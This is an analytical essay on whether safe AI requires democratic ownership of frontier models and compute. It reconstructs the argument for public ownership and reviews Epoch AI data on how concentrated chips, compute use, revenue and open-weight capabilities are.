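# Would Safe AI Require Democratic Ownership of Frontier Models and Compute?

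## The claim and what its terms mean

Democratic ownership of AI is the proposal that the public should own the most capable AI systems and the hardware that runs them, and should decide democratically what those systems do. Its supporters believe that powerful AI will be safe and broadly beneficial only if the public has this ownership and control. Some add that a society would first have to change its economic system.

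People have argued for more than a century over who should own productive assets, and in 2026 that argument extended to AI companies in American politics. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, a June 2026 op-ed, US senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in their own stock, so that the federal government would gain votes and board seats as well as a share of the wealth. Dustin Guastella, in Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that the public built AI and should therefore own it. The journalist Spencer Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction and concludes that it cannot stay in the hands of oligarchs. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, see the underlying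 problem as an economy organised around growth. The political theorist Markus Furendal (2024) is more guarded. In *Collective ownership of AI*, he finds the case strongest where private AI companies could gather enough power to threaten the institutions that protect justice and democracy.

Much of the opposition comes from defenders of free markets. The R Street Institute, a US think tank, rejects both "hard" nationalisation (outright government ownership) and "soft" nationalisation (public equity stakes). But the dispute does not divide neatly along party lines. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* criticises President Trump's sympathy for public stakes, while Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) opposes such stakes from the left, arguing that AI is a tool for cheapening labour and would remain one under a new owner.

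### What there is to own

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. To train the model, the developer uses software that passes text, images and other data through it and adjusts the weights after each batch to improve the outputs. Once training stops, anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. Copying the file costs almost nothing, but training and running a frontier model both take large numbers of specialised chips, and a chip that is busy with one customer's job is not available for another's. "Compute" means these chips and the data centres that house them, and also the calculating capacity they supply.

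Chips differ in computing power, so the research group Epoch AI counts compute in H100-equivalents. Its *AI Chip Owners* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100. The result for Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

Most of this compute belongs to the hyperscalers, the very large cloud and internet companies Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. They use some of it for their own products and laboratories, and most of them rent out capacity as cloud services. AI developers are the organisations that train frontier models. Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratories use chips that their parent companies own, while OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent from cloud companies. A developer normally owns its model's weights and keeps them secret, selling access to the model through an app or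 a paid connection for other software. Some developers instead publish the weights of a model, making it an open-weight model, which anyone may download.

Besides the weights and the chips, people can own the company that develops the model. A shareholder has no direct title to the weights, only a claim on the firm that holds them, and most proposals for public ownership concern shares. Furendal points out that nobody can own machine learning as such, because it is a body of mathematical and statistical methods, but a particular model such as OpenAI's GPT-4 can plausibly count as its developer's property.

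Frontier AI therefore has several owners, at different levels. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) traces a chain from the model to the compute, the application and the deployment, and finds no organisation that holds all of it. Google probably comes closest. Epoch AI estimates that it held more compute than anyone else at the end of 2025, mostly on chips it designed. Google also trains frontier models and sells products built on them.

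### The argument in five premises

Few defenders of democratic ownership set out their reasoning step by step, and they do not all rely on the same steps. The argument below is therefore a reconstruction from several of them.

1. A few organisations control frontier AI, and they or others like them will go on doing so.
2. Concentrated private control leads to unsafe or dystopian outcomes.
3. Regulation and taxes cannot prevent those outcomes.
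4. Collective ownership under democratic governance can prevent them.
5. Such ownership requires fundamental economic change.

Premise 1 combines a measurement of concentration with a forecast that it will last. Concentration is the degree to which a few organisations hold most of a market, a resource or a capability. The argument depends more on the forecast, because there would be little reason to transfer ownership now if competition or cheaper technology were going to spread control anyway.

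Premise 2 covers two kinds of outcome that writers often conflate. An outcome is unsafe when an AI system causes great harm through accident or misuse, or because people lose control of it. It is dystopian, as used here, when the system works just as its owners wish and everyone else loses political power or a livelihood. Sanders warns of both in his op-ed, writing that AI might come to function independently of humans and that a handful of billionaires could determine the future. But evidence for one is not evidence for the other, because a company could gather alarming political power despite excellent technical safeguards, or release something dangerous without having any political ambitions.

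Furendal gives the fullest argument for premise 3. He writes that while AI stays private, citizens can only react to AI companies' decisions or try to limit them. The companies can also weaken regulation by lobbying. They have structural power too, because a government that wants jobs and investment from mobile capital may drop a tax or restriction before anyone asks. The corporate power that made regulation necessary would then also make it fail. This is a real difficulty, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the premise states. It shows that powerful companies might undermine regulation, not that they will, and they might use the same means to block or dilute a transfer of ownership.

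Premises 1 to 3 together are meant to establish that private ownership must end. The forecast in premise 1 rules out control dispersing through market forces or a break-up of the largest firms. Premise 3 rules out leaving the owners in place under stricter rules, and it has to cover a moratorium on training frontier models, since that is one such rule. Premise 4 is needed because someone who accepted only the first three could conclude that no arrangement makes frontier AI safe. With premise 4 but without premise 3, public ownership would be one workable option among several, and the claim could not include the word "only".

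Premises 1 to 4 can all hold without premise 5. Fundamental economic change here means changing the rules by which an economy allocates investment and ownership, beyond taxing or regulating the existing system. Sanders's fund would take half the stock of a few companies and otherwise leave the stock market and private investment as they are, so a supporter of the fund can accept the first four premises and reject the fifth. O'Neill and colleagues go further, since they want AI companies to be collectively owned in an economy that has given up growth as its goal. A critic may also accept premise 5 and use it to argue against the whole scheme, because a remedy that first requires a different economy will, in the critic's view, arrive too late.

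### Ownership as a bundle of rights

The claim that the public should "own" AI is less specific than it seems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) explains that many philosophers and lawyers follow the jurist Tony Honoré in treating ownership as a bundle of separate rights that varies from case to case. Different people can hold different rights in the bundle. For example, a landlord and a tenant divide the rights to a house, and a mortgage lender may hold another.

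The most important division for AI is between control rights, which determine how an asset is used, and income rights, which determine who receives what it earns. The philosopher John Christman worked out this distinction in the 1990s. The right to exclude others and the right to transfer the asset are also worth separating, because proposals for AI often reassign them independently.

| Right | Over a model's weights | Over chips and data centres |
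|---|---|---|
| Control | Deciding what to train, when to release it and which uses to refuse | Deciding which jobs run and how much capacity each gets |
| Income | Subscriptions and licence fees | Rent from cloud customers |
| Exclusion | Keeping the file secret; refusing a customer | Turning away a tenant |
| Transfer | Selling the weights or giving them away | Selling the chips or pledging them to a lender |

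Control rights and income rights are harder to separate than a table suggests. Weithman (1995), reviewing Christman, asked which category includes the right to run a business on one's own property, since it brings in income but also looks like a way of using the property as one likes. Selling access to a frontier model raises the same question, because the decision to serve a customer is both a decision about use and a source of revenue. A public body that held only income rights would still depend on other people's control decisions.

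Philosophers also disagree about which right is central to ownership. Some say it is the right to exclude others, while others stress the power to set the agenda for a resource. Exclusion is hard to maintain for model weights. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) recall in *Democratising AI* that Meta limited access to the weights of its LLaMA language model to academic researchers and others it approved case by case, and that the weights leaked onto a public file-sharing network within about a week. Meta could no longer exclude people from that model, but it kept its power to set the agenda, including deciding what to train next. Anyone who wants the public to govern frontier AI presumably wants that power more than possession of any one model's weights.

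Another version of the bundle of rights comes from the study of fisheries and forests. Schlager and Ostrom, in *Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources*, rank rights holders on a scale from authorised user through claimant and proprietor to owner. Sterner and Coria list the underlying rights as access, withdrawal (using the resource productively for profit), management, exclusion and alienation (selling or leasing the resource). A person who pays for a chatbot has access. A business that builds a product on someone else's model has access and withdrawal. The developer keeps management, exclusion and alienation, even if the subscription price falls.

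The bundle view makes premise 3 harder to defend, because regulation already takes rights out of the owner's bundle. A factory owner may not run a dangerous machine however he likes, and the owner of a historic building may not knock it down. The Stanford Encyclopedia observes that if public agencies controlled enough of the decisions about such a building, its "owner" would look more like a steward of society's choices. Similarly, a regulator that could veto any training run and any release would hold a large part of the control rights without owning any shares. There is no sharp line between strict regulation and partial public ownership, so a defender of premise 3 has to say what a public owner could do that such a regulator could not. One plausible answer is that an owner can start things, for instance by directing research towards a public need, while a regulator mostly stops them.

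### Forms of collective ownership

Collective ownership means ownership by a state, a public fund, a cooperative or another body that acts for a wide group of people. These forms give the public very different amounts of control.

Under state ownership, a government department, agency or public company holds the asset. A state can nationalise an existing AI developer or found its own laboratory. European researchers have discussed founding a "CERN for AI", named after the particle physics laboratory. Voters influence such a body indirectly, through elections and ministers. Models trained in California also affect people in Kenya and Brazil, who would have no say in an American public company. Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* summarises the view of Cecilia Rikap, who calls American nationalisation a "nationalist trap" and wants international democratic control instead.

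A public fund owns shares in companies and leaves others to run them. The best-known type is the sovereign wealth fund, which a state owns and invests for the public's benefit. Norway's, which grew out of oil revenue, is worth more than $2 trillion, and Alaska's has paid residents a yearly dividend for decades. Whether a fund has any control over a company depends on whether its shares carry votes, how many votes it has and whether its managers cast them.

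In a cooperative, the members own and govern the enterprise, usually with one vote each. They may be workers, customers or other firms. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* gives the examples of Visa, which began as a cooperative of banks, and the Associated Press, which local newspapers formed in the nineteenth century. A workers' cooperative at an AI developer would be democratic internally, but its members would still be a small, well-paid group with money at stake. The Collective Intelligence Project favours more power for employees but warns that they cannot always be relied on to act in the public interest. O'Neill and colleagues also note that all of humanity has a stake in AI.

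A commons is a resource that a community of users governs under rules it makes itself. People often confuse it with open access, where anyone may take what they like. The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that shared pastures end in ruin because each herder gets the full benefit of adding an animal but bears only part of the damage. The political economist Elinor Ostrom replied that Hardin had described open access, and she documented fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities had managed for very long periods by setting boundaries, monitoring use and punishing abuse in graded steps. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, applies Ostrom's principles to AI. He argues that a commons differs most sharply from a firm or a regulator in who can change the rules. A firm's owners set its rules, and a regulator's rules are set by statute, but in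 a commons most of the people affected by the rules can take part in changing them.

Millions of people hold stock in the large technology companies, which is collective ownership in a loose sense, but votes are attached to shares rather than to people. Managers usually hold the real control, though at some companies the founder does. Furendal gives the example of Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg is chair, chief executive and, through special voting shares, the controlling shareholder.

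A purpose trust holds a company, or some decisive rights in it, to serve a written mission. It fits none of these headings. Anthropic has a trust that selects part of its board, and Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (2026) recommends purpose trusts as a pluralistic alternative to state ownership. Such a trust can restrain the pursuit of profit, but it is democratic only if its trustees answer to somebody outside it.

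### What "democratise" can mean

Democratic governance here means decision-making in which those affected have an equal say, directly or through representatives they can remove. Companies that promise to "democratise AI" rarely mean this. Seger and colleagues studied how the phrase is used, especially by AI laboratories, and found four meanings.

Democratising *use* means making AI tools cheap and easy for many people to use. Microsoft had this in mind when it spoke of taking AI out of "the ivory towers". Democratising *development* means letting more people help to build AI, as when over a thousand volunteers around the world produced BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. Democratising *profits* means sharing the money made from AI more widely. Proposals range from taxes that fund a basic income to the Windfall Clause, a pledge that would bind AI companies to give away part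 of any profits above a very high threshold, such as one percent of world economic output. Seger and colleagues use the term *profits*, while the Collective Intelligence Project and *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) later used *benefits*. Democratising *governance* means giving the wider public more influence over decisions about AI.

These aims can conflict. An AI system for discovering drugs can also help to discover poisons, and most people have no use for it, so an informed public might well vote to restrict access. That vote would democratise governance but reduce the democratisation of use. Seger and colleagues conclude that governance takes precedence, because wide access or profit-sharing is desirable only to the extent that the people affected would endorse it. They suggest saying "broad accessibility" when a speaker means only that everyone can use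 a tool.

*AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) argues that "democratization" usually means leasing access while the owner keeps control. It also argues that democratic control of large language models is illusory because making them takes so much technical and organisational effort. The first point is hard to dispute, but the second is more doubtful, because governments already run power grids and space programmes of comparable complexity, some under tolerable democratic supervision.

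Furendal, citing the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, calls the phrase notoriously vague, since writers often reduce it to wide and equal access. Himmelreich's *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022) also objects to the demand when it is clear. It argues that the case for involving more people in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment, rests on weak grounds. This objection to broad and direct participation leaves room for control through existing political institutions. *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) answers eight common sceptical arguments but concedes that people still disagree about what the phrase means.

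Premise 4 requires the fourth sense, which is still ambiguous. Seger and colleagues list several methods for democratising governance, including legislation and standards, bodies that bring different interests together, public consultations, and assemblies of citizens chosen by lot. None of these requires a change of owner. The Collective Intelligence Project, using the same four headings, describes democratic governance as "co-ownership over models". Anyone who adopts this second definition has already assumed premise 3. It seems better to define ownership and governance separately, which leaves open whether the public can have one without the other.

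### Hard cases

Several existing or proposed arrangements fall between these categories.

One is a public stake without votes. Mariella Moon (2026), in Engadget, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested that leading AI companies could give US sovereign funds five percent of their equity. If the shares carried no votes, the public would have only a right to income. That would be part-ownership in law, and it would democratise benefits in Seger and colleagues' sense, but it would not satisfy premise 4. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* adds that a "non-controlling claim" may suit the companies, since giving up a little equity could cost them less than punitive regulation or a break-up.

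An open-weight release has nearly the opposite profile. The developer permanently gives up the power to exclude others from one model, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Everyone can use the model, and many can take part in development. But no collective body makes decisions, so in Ostrom's terms the result is closer to open access than to a commons. The developer still chooses what to train next. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) argues that open weights are necessary for outside auditing but insufficient for democratic legitimacy, because the scarce resource is training compute. The published models may also not be frontier models. An October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities.

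A model owned by an autocratic state fails the test of democratic governance if the people cannot remove their rulers, even though those rulers will say that they hold it for the people. Furendal warns that a small political elite could abuse collective ownership of this kind. Epoch AI's category of Chinese compute, however, covers chips sold to companies based in China and does not imply that the Chinese government owns them. State ownership can also fall short of democratic governance inside a democracy. Meyerson (2026), writing about President Trump's enthusiasm for government co-ownership of companies, quotes the American socialist Michael Harrington as saying that "any idiot can nationalize a company". Harrington thought it was harder to socialise one, and Meyerson thinks Trump's stakes chiefly enlarge the power of one man.

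Pension funds are a milder case. Sanders notes that public pension funds in the United States already hold hundreds of billions of dollars in company stock, and *Who Can Say No?* estimates that the largest asset managers, pension funds and sovereign funds have trillions in exposure to frontier AI. Through their pensions, teachers and nurses already own some of the AI industry and receive income from it, while professional managers cast the votes under a legal duty to look after the members' money. This kind of wide ownership spreads the gains somewhat but leaves control roughly where it was.

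OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, fit the last case because they own their weights and rent their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and owned very little of that hardware. Its cloud providers cannot freely read the weights or decide what the model will refuse to do, but they can set the price of capacity and rent the chips to someone else when a contract ends. Some providers are also competitors. Anthropic, for example, rents from Google, which trains its own frontier models. If the public bought all of OpenAI, it would own the weights and the rental contracts, but very few of the chips.

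A cooperative that trained its own model would have to rent compute from the same companies. Tortorici and Scholz (2026), in *Socialist Co-Ops Against Silicon Valley Empires*, think these companies' scale gives them structural power that democratic institutions cannot realistically match. Sanders's bill, as summarised in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* (Avi-Yonah, 2026), would make companies that own both models and data centres separate their AI business from the rest and give the public a stake in the AI business alone. The public would then own a share of the compute only if the data centres counted as part of the AI business.

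## How concentrated frontier AI is today

Premise 1 begins with a count of who controls frontier AI, and that count depends on whether one looks at the companies that design chips, manufacture them, own them, or use them to train and run models. A few companies do several of these things, but concentration in one activity is weak evidence of concentration in another. Most of the measurements come from one research group, Epoch AI, which compiles them from company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. Its methods are public, but an error in them would affect much of what outsiders know about how compute is distributed.

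### Chip design and manufacture

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts Nvidia's sales at more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the sales of all designers at roughly 20 million, so Nvidia accounted for about two-thirds. Its strongest rival is probably Google, which gets its TPU chips through Broadcom. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined capacity of 2 million H100s. That was double the capacity shipped in the previous quarter and a tenth of what the whole industry had sold by the end of 2025.

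Chip manufacturing is even more concentrated. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design competing AI chips, but all four depend on one Taiwanese company, TSMC, to make their most advanced ones. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, fast memory that sits next to the processor, and nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that memory made up 63 percent of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52 percent in early 2024. If the American government acquired every American developer and data centre, it would still depend on factories in Taiwan and South Korea.

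### Chip ownership

Five companies own most of the finished chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in the first quarter of 2024. Google had about a quarter, or roughly five million H100-equivalents, and Meta had about a tenth.

The dataset behind these shares dates from April 2026, when Epoch AI published *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch works out how many chips each vendor has sold, then divides them among the buyers. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers brought in about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, and Epoch relies on analysts' estimates to split that half among named companies. Epoch uses "ownership" informally and may credit a data centre to a technology company even if outside investors own part of it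 or a lender holds it as collateral. The estimates leave out chips smuggled into China. They also count most chips from when the vendor books the sale, which may be months before they are switched on.

Epoch AI originally put the five companies' share of compute at about two-thirds, up from about 60 percent at the start of 2024. Its later estimates are a few points higher at both dates, but the rise is similar, so the trend seems more reliable than the level. The rise is fairly gentle. The world's stock of compute tripled in 2025 alone, so owners outside the five together had more than twice as much compute at the end of 2025 as in early 2024, even though their share fell from 37 to 29 percent.

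### Chip use

Cloud companies rent out much of the compute they own, so the largest users are not the same as the largest owners. In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025 for research, training and running their models. The five include Meta Superintelligence Labs, which is Meta's frontier AI division, and SpaceXAI, which is Elon Musk's former xAI and now part of SpaceX. The percentages give each median estimate as a share of the five developers' total, and then as a share of 16 million H100-equivalents, Epoch's reference figure for the compute in operation worldwide.

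| Developer | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of the five | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4% | 10.9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8% | 9.9% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4% | 7.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3% | 6.2% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0% | 3.8% |
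| Total | 6,127,000 | | 100% | 38.3% |

The evidence is better for some developers than for others. OpenAI disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips from that capacity, using the mix of chips Nvidia sold each year and the power each type of server draws. As a check, it divided OpenAI's reported cloud bill by the rental price of chips, which gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents, compared with 1.74 million from the power-based estimate.

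The figure for Anthropic rests mainly on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. A competitor's guess is weak evidence, and this one fits poorly with reports that Anthropic's cloud bill in 2025 was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. But one Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, and Anthropic rented many other chips, so a total above one million is plausible. For Google and Meta, Epoch has a fair idea of how much compute the parent companies own but has to estimate how much of it goes to frontier models rather than to advertising systems or, in Google's case, cloud customers.

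Epoch AI concluded in May 2026 that these five developers probably used less than half of the world's compute. The margin is modest, and the conclusion depends on the delay before new chips are put to use. If the delay is one quarter, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, and the five used 38 percent of them, based on the September estimates. With no delay, the total is 20 million and their share is 31 percent. With a two-quarter delay, the total is 12 million and their share is 51 percent. The rest of the compute probably ran smaller developers' language models, open-weight models, image generators, scientific software and social media recommender systems.

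### An index that depends on the market

Economists often summarise concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, define it as the sum of squared market shares. It runs from near zero, when a great many small firms compete, to 10,000, when one firm has the whole market. Squaring the shares gives large firms extra weight. If the market consists of the five developers alone, the index is

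28.4² + 25.8² + 19.4² + 16.3² + 10.0² ≈ 2,200.

The US merger guidelines of 2023 treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. But if the market is all the compute in operation, the same five developers contribute only

10.9² + 9.9² + 7.4² + 6.2² + 3.8² ≈ 325.

Other users add to the second figure, but not much if they are small. If none of them used more than SpaceXAI, the whole index would stay under 600, far below the threshold.

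The five developers are the same in both calculations. Five equal firms would score 2,000, so nearly all of the first result comes from the decision to count only five. Errors in the estimates matter much less. Even if DeepMind were at the top of its range and OpenAI at the bottom of its range, the first index would rise only to about 2,500.

The right market to measure depends on the concern. A customer who needs a frontier model this week has few suppliers, because chips in use for ranking Instagram posts cannot meet that need. The five-firm market slightly overstates concentration, since it leaves out Chinese developers and the laboratories inside Microsoft and Amazon. The wider market is more relevant to whether a newcomer could train a frontier model, because the owners of those chips could put them to other work or rent them out. Premise 1 concerns control of frontier AI, so the narrow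 market is the more natural choice, but the premise's forecast that control will stay narrow depends partly on the wider market.

The index for owners falls between the two. Google's share of a quarter and Meta's of a tenth contribute 725 points, and the other three hyperscalers, which together hold about 36 percent, add at least 430. The worldwide index for owners is therefore at least 1,150, well above the figure for users.

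### Whether two developers could use most of the world's compute

Use could become more concentrated quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of operating compute at the end of 2025. Suppose the true share was 20 percent, that the pair's compute grows fourfold each year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, and that the world total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

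share after *n* years = 20% × (4/3)ⁿ

The result is 27 percent after one year, 36 after two, 47 after three, 63 after four and 84 after five. Epoch rounds the last figure to about 80 percent.

Epoch calls this a "naïve illustration", and the formula gives an impossible 112 percent in the sixth year. The result is also sensitive to the inputs. From a starting share of 15 percent, the pair would reach 63 percent in five years. If they outgrew the world by a tenth each year instead of a third, they would go from 20 percent to only 32 percent over the same period. Epoch does not think two years of growth are enough to establish a trend.

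Chip production also limits the leading developers' growth. Two companies with a small share of computing capacity can grow by taking it from other users, but once they have most of it, they can grow only as fast as the industry makes chips. To keep their compute growing fourfold after that, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year. Capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost one percent of world output. Epoch thinks such increases would be feasible only if AI began to accelerate economic growth dramatically. Otherwise the leaders' growth must slow, possibly after they already dominate the industry.

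Data from late 2026 are consistent with a rise in the leading developers' share of global AI compute, but do not settle how fast it is rising. Luke Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the compute sold in new chips each quarter has grown more slowly, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, growth in total capacity will slow towards the same rate. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* finds that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. A dollar usually buys more computing power each year, so both developers' capacity has probably grown faster than their spending and continued to outpace the world's.

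Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects them to get there much sooner. In remarks summarised in *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, he forecasts that the two companies will control most of the world's usable AI compute by 2028. He expects them to be taking half of all new capacity by the end of 2027. He also expects each new generation of chips to do three to five times as much work per watt, so that recent additions soon outweigh all older capacity. But the owners of the other half of the new capacity get the better chips too, so companies that began with a fifth of the total cannot reach a majority by taking half of the additions. For the forecast to hold, their share of new chips would have to keep rising well past half.

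### Revenue and spending

Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic has grown faster than at almost any other company of their size. Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, compare the companies' run rates, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year. OpenAI's rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to more than $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's reached a reported $65 billion by the end of July 2026, and the two companies' combined rate went from $30 billion to $105 billion in about eight months. The most recent figure for Anthropic is $81 billion as of October 31, 2026, according to EconoTimes (2026). Epoch AI found in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms together earned about 10 percent as much from AI as the two American companies.

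These numbers don't give market shares for the whole industry, because Google, Meta and SpaceX earn money from AI inside much larger businesses. They do show that two developers that were small companies a few years ago are taking in a great deal of new income and spending most of it on compute. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's bill for chips and data centres at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, three times as much as the year before.

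Anthropic's commitments for later years are larger. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports from the company's stock-market filing that it had promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. A week later, EconoTimes put the total at $901 billion, with about half due by the end of 2030. The total is eleven times Anthropic's annual run rate, so the company is relying on years of further growth.

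Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the hyperscalers will spend $770 billion on capital projects in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch puts the initial cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion. At that price, a newcomer, public or private, would need roughly $70 billion to match the capacity OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, and OpenAI would be using more by the time the data centres were finished.

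### National shares

Frontier AI is more concentrated by country than by company. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) puts the American share of world compute at about 75 percent, China's at 15 percent and the European Union's at 5 percent. It uses these figures to argue that middle-sized countries should pool their resources because none could afford to keep up alone.

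The percentages are not reliable enough for the argument. They come from Epoch data on AI supercomputers, and the memo's chart for October 2025 covers only about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, less than a tenth of what vendors had sold by then. The missing chips may be distributed differently. A national share can also refer either to where the chips are or to who owns them, and the two differ because American hyperscalers build many data centres abroad. An American company's data centre in Ireland, for example, is subject to Irish planning law, but the company decides which jobs it runs.

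A November 2026 report in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the computing capacity of Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre. American developers have produced every model at the frontier of Epoch's capabilities index since 2023. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

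Concentration by country matters as much to the ownership debate as any company's share. If the United States nationalised its developers, control of frontier AI would pass from several American companies to the US government, but by most of these measures the rest of the world's position would not change.

### How far open-weight models lag

A developer loses exclusive control of a capability once anyone can download an equally good model. Epoch AI measured how long that takes using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date when no available model was significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, up from about three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

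A four-month lag is probably an underestimate. Epoch counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5 percent of statistical resamples, which is a generous test. When Epoch required the open-weight model's actual score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. Closed developers sometimes hold back their best models, which leaves those models out of the comparison.

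Other measurements fall in a similar range. The programmer yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) used a different index and found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model at the time scored 60 on that index, while GLM-5.2 scored 51. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August that the UK's AI Security Institute had found a lag of four to seven months in cybersecurity. The October estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, six to seven months, is at the upper end of that range. It is unclear whether the gap is closing, since Semafor described it as narrowing in cybersecurity a few months after Epoch had found it slightly wider overall.

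A lag of this length weakens the version of premise 1 in which owning a particular model gives lasting power, because the public will be able to download a comparable model for free within a year. A developer that consistently stays several months ahead may still have lasting power, especially in a field such as cybersecurity, where the first to find a weakness can exploit it before others know of it.

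The group of open-weight developers is also changing. Longpre and colleagues studied 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40 to 60 percent of downloads. Among models created in the year to August 2025, all American developers together had 16 percent of downloads and Chinese developers had 17 percent, while individuals and international online groups had more than half. Longpre and colleagues nevertheless think two Chinese model families, DeepSeek and Qwen, could be the start of a new consolidation. Downloads measure popularity, and many of the most popular models are small and clearly not at the frontier.

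### Evidence against consolidation

The lead in capabilities has changed hands several times. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models, OpenAI held the record at the end of 2024, Google took it on 31 March 2025, and OpenAI took it back 16 days later. By the spring of 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were within about four points of each other on the same index, with overlapping margins of error. Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI in revenue. You and Bye put Anthropic's run rate at only $1 billion at the start of 2025.

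This kind of rotation is good evidence against a monopoly, but weaker evidence against premise 1, which is consistent with a few organisations, or others like them, taking turns in the lead.

New entrants are more of a challenge to the premise. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and by the end of 2025 it was using more than 600,000 H100-equivalents. In 2026 it agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. The deal makes xAI's entry harder to interpret, because xAI added a new owner of compute but much of that compute went to a developer already among the leaders.

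More compute does not reliably produce more capability either. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scored slightly higher than xAI's Grok 4 from July 2025. Epoch estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took about one percent as much compute as training Grok 4, though it labels the Grok 4 figure speculative. A follower can apparently reach a given level of capability with far less compute than the first company to get there, which helps to explain why the lag is months rather than years.

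The two developers with the fastest-growing revenue depend on other companies for nearly all their chips. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, which Nolan attributes mainly to compute bought at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long-term contracts. Price cuts and discounts also reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, a possible sign of competition. OpenAI does not control all the compute that runs its models, because Microsoft also serves them to its own customers on its own chips. Microsoft's capacity for this may be up to a quarter of OpenAI's, and OpenAI has received no share of the revenue since April 2026.

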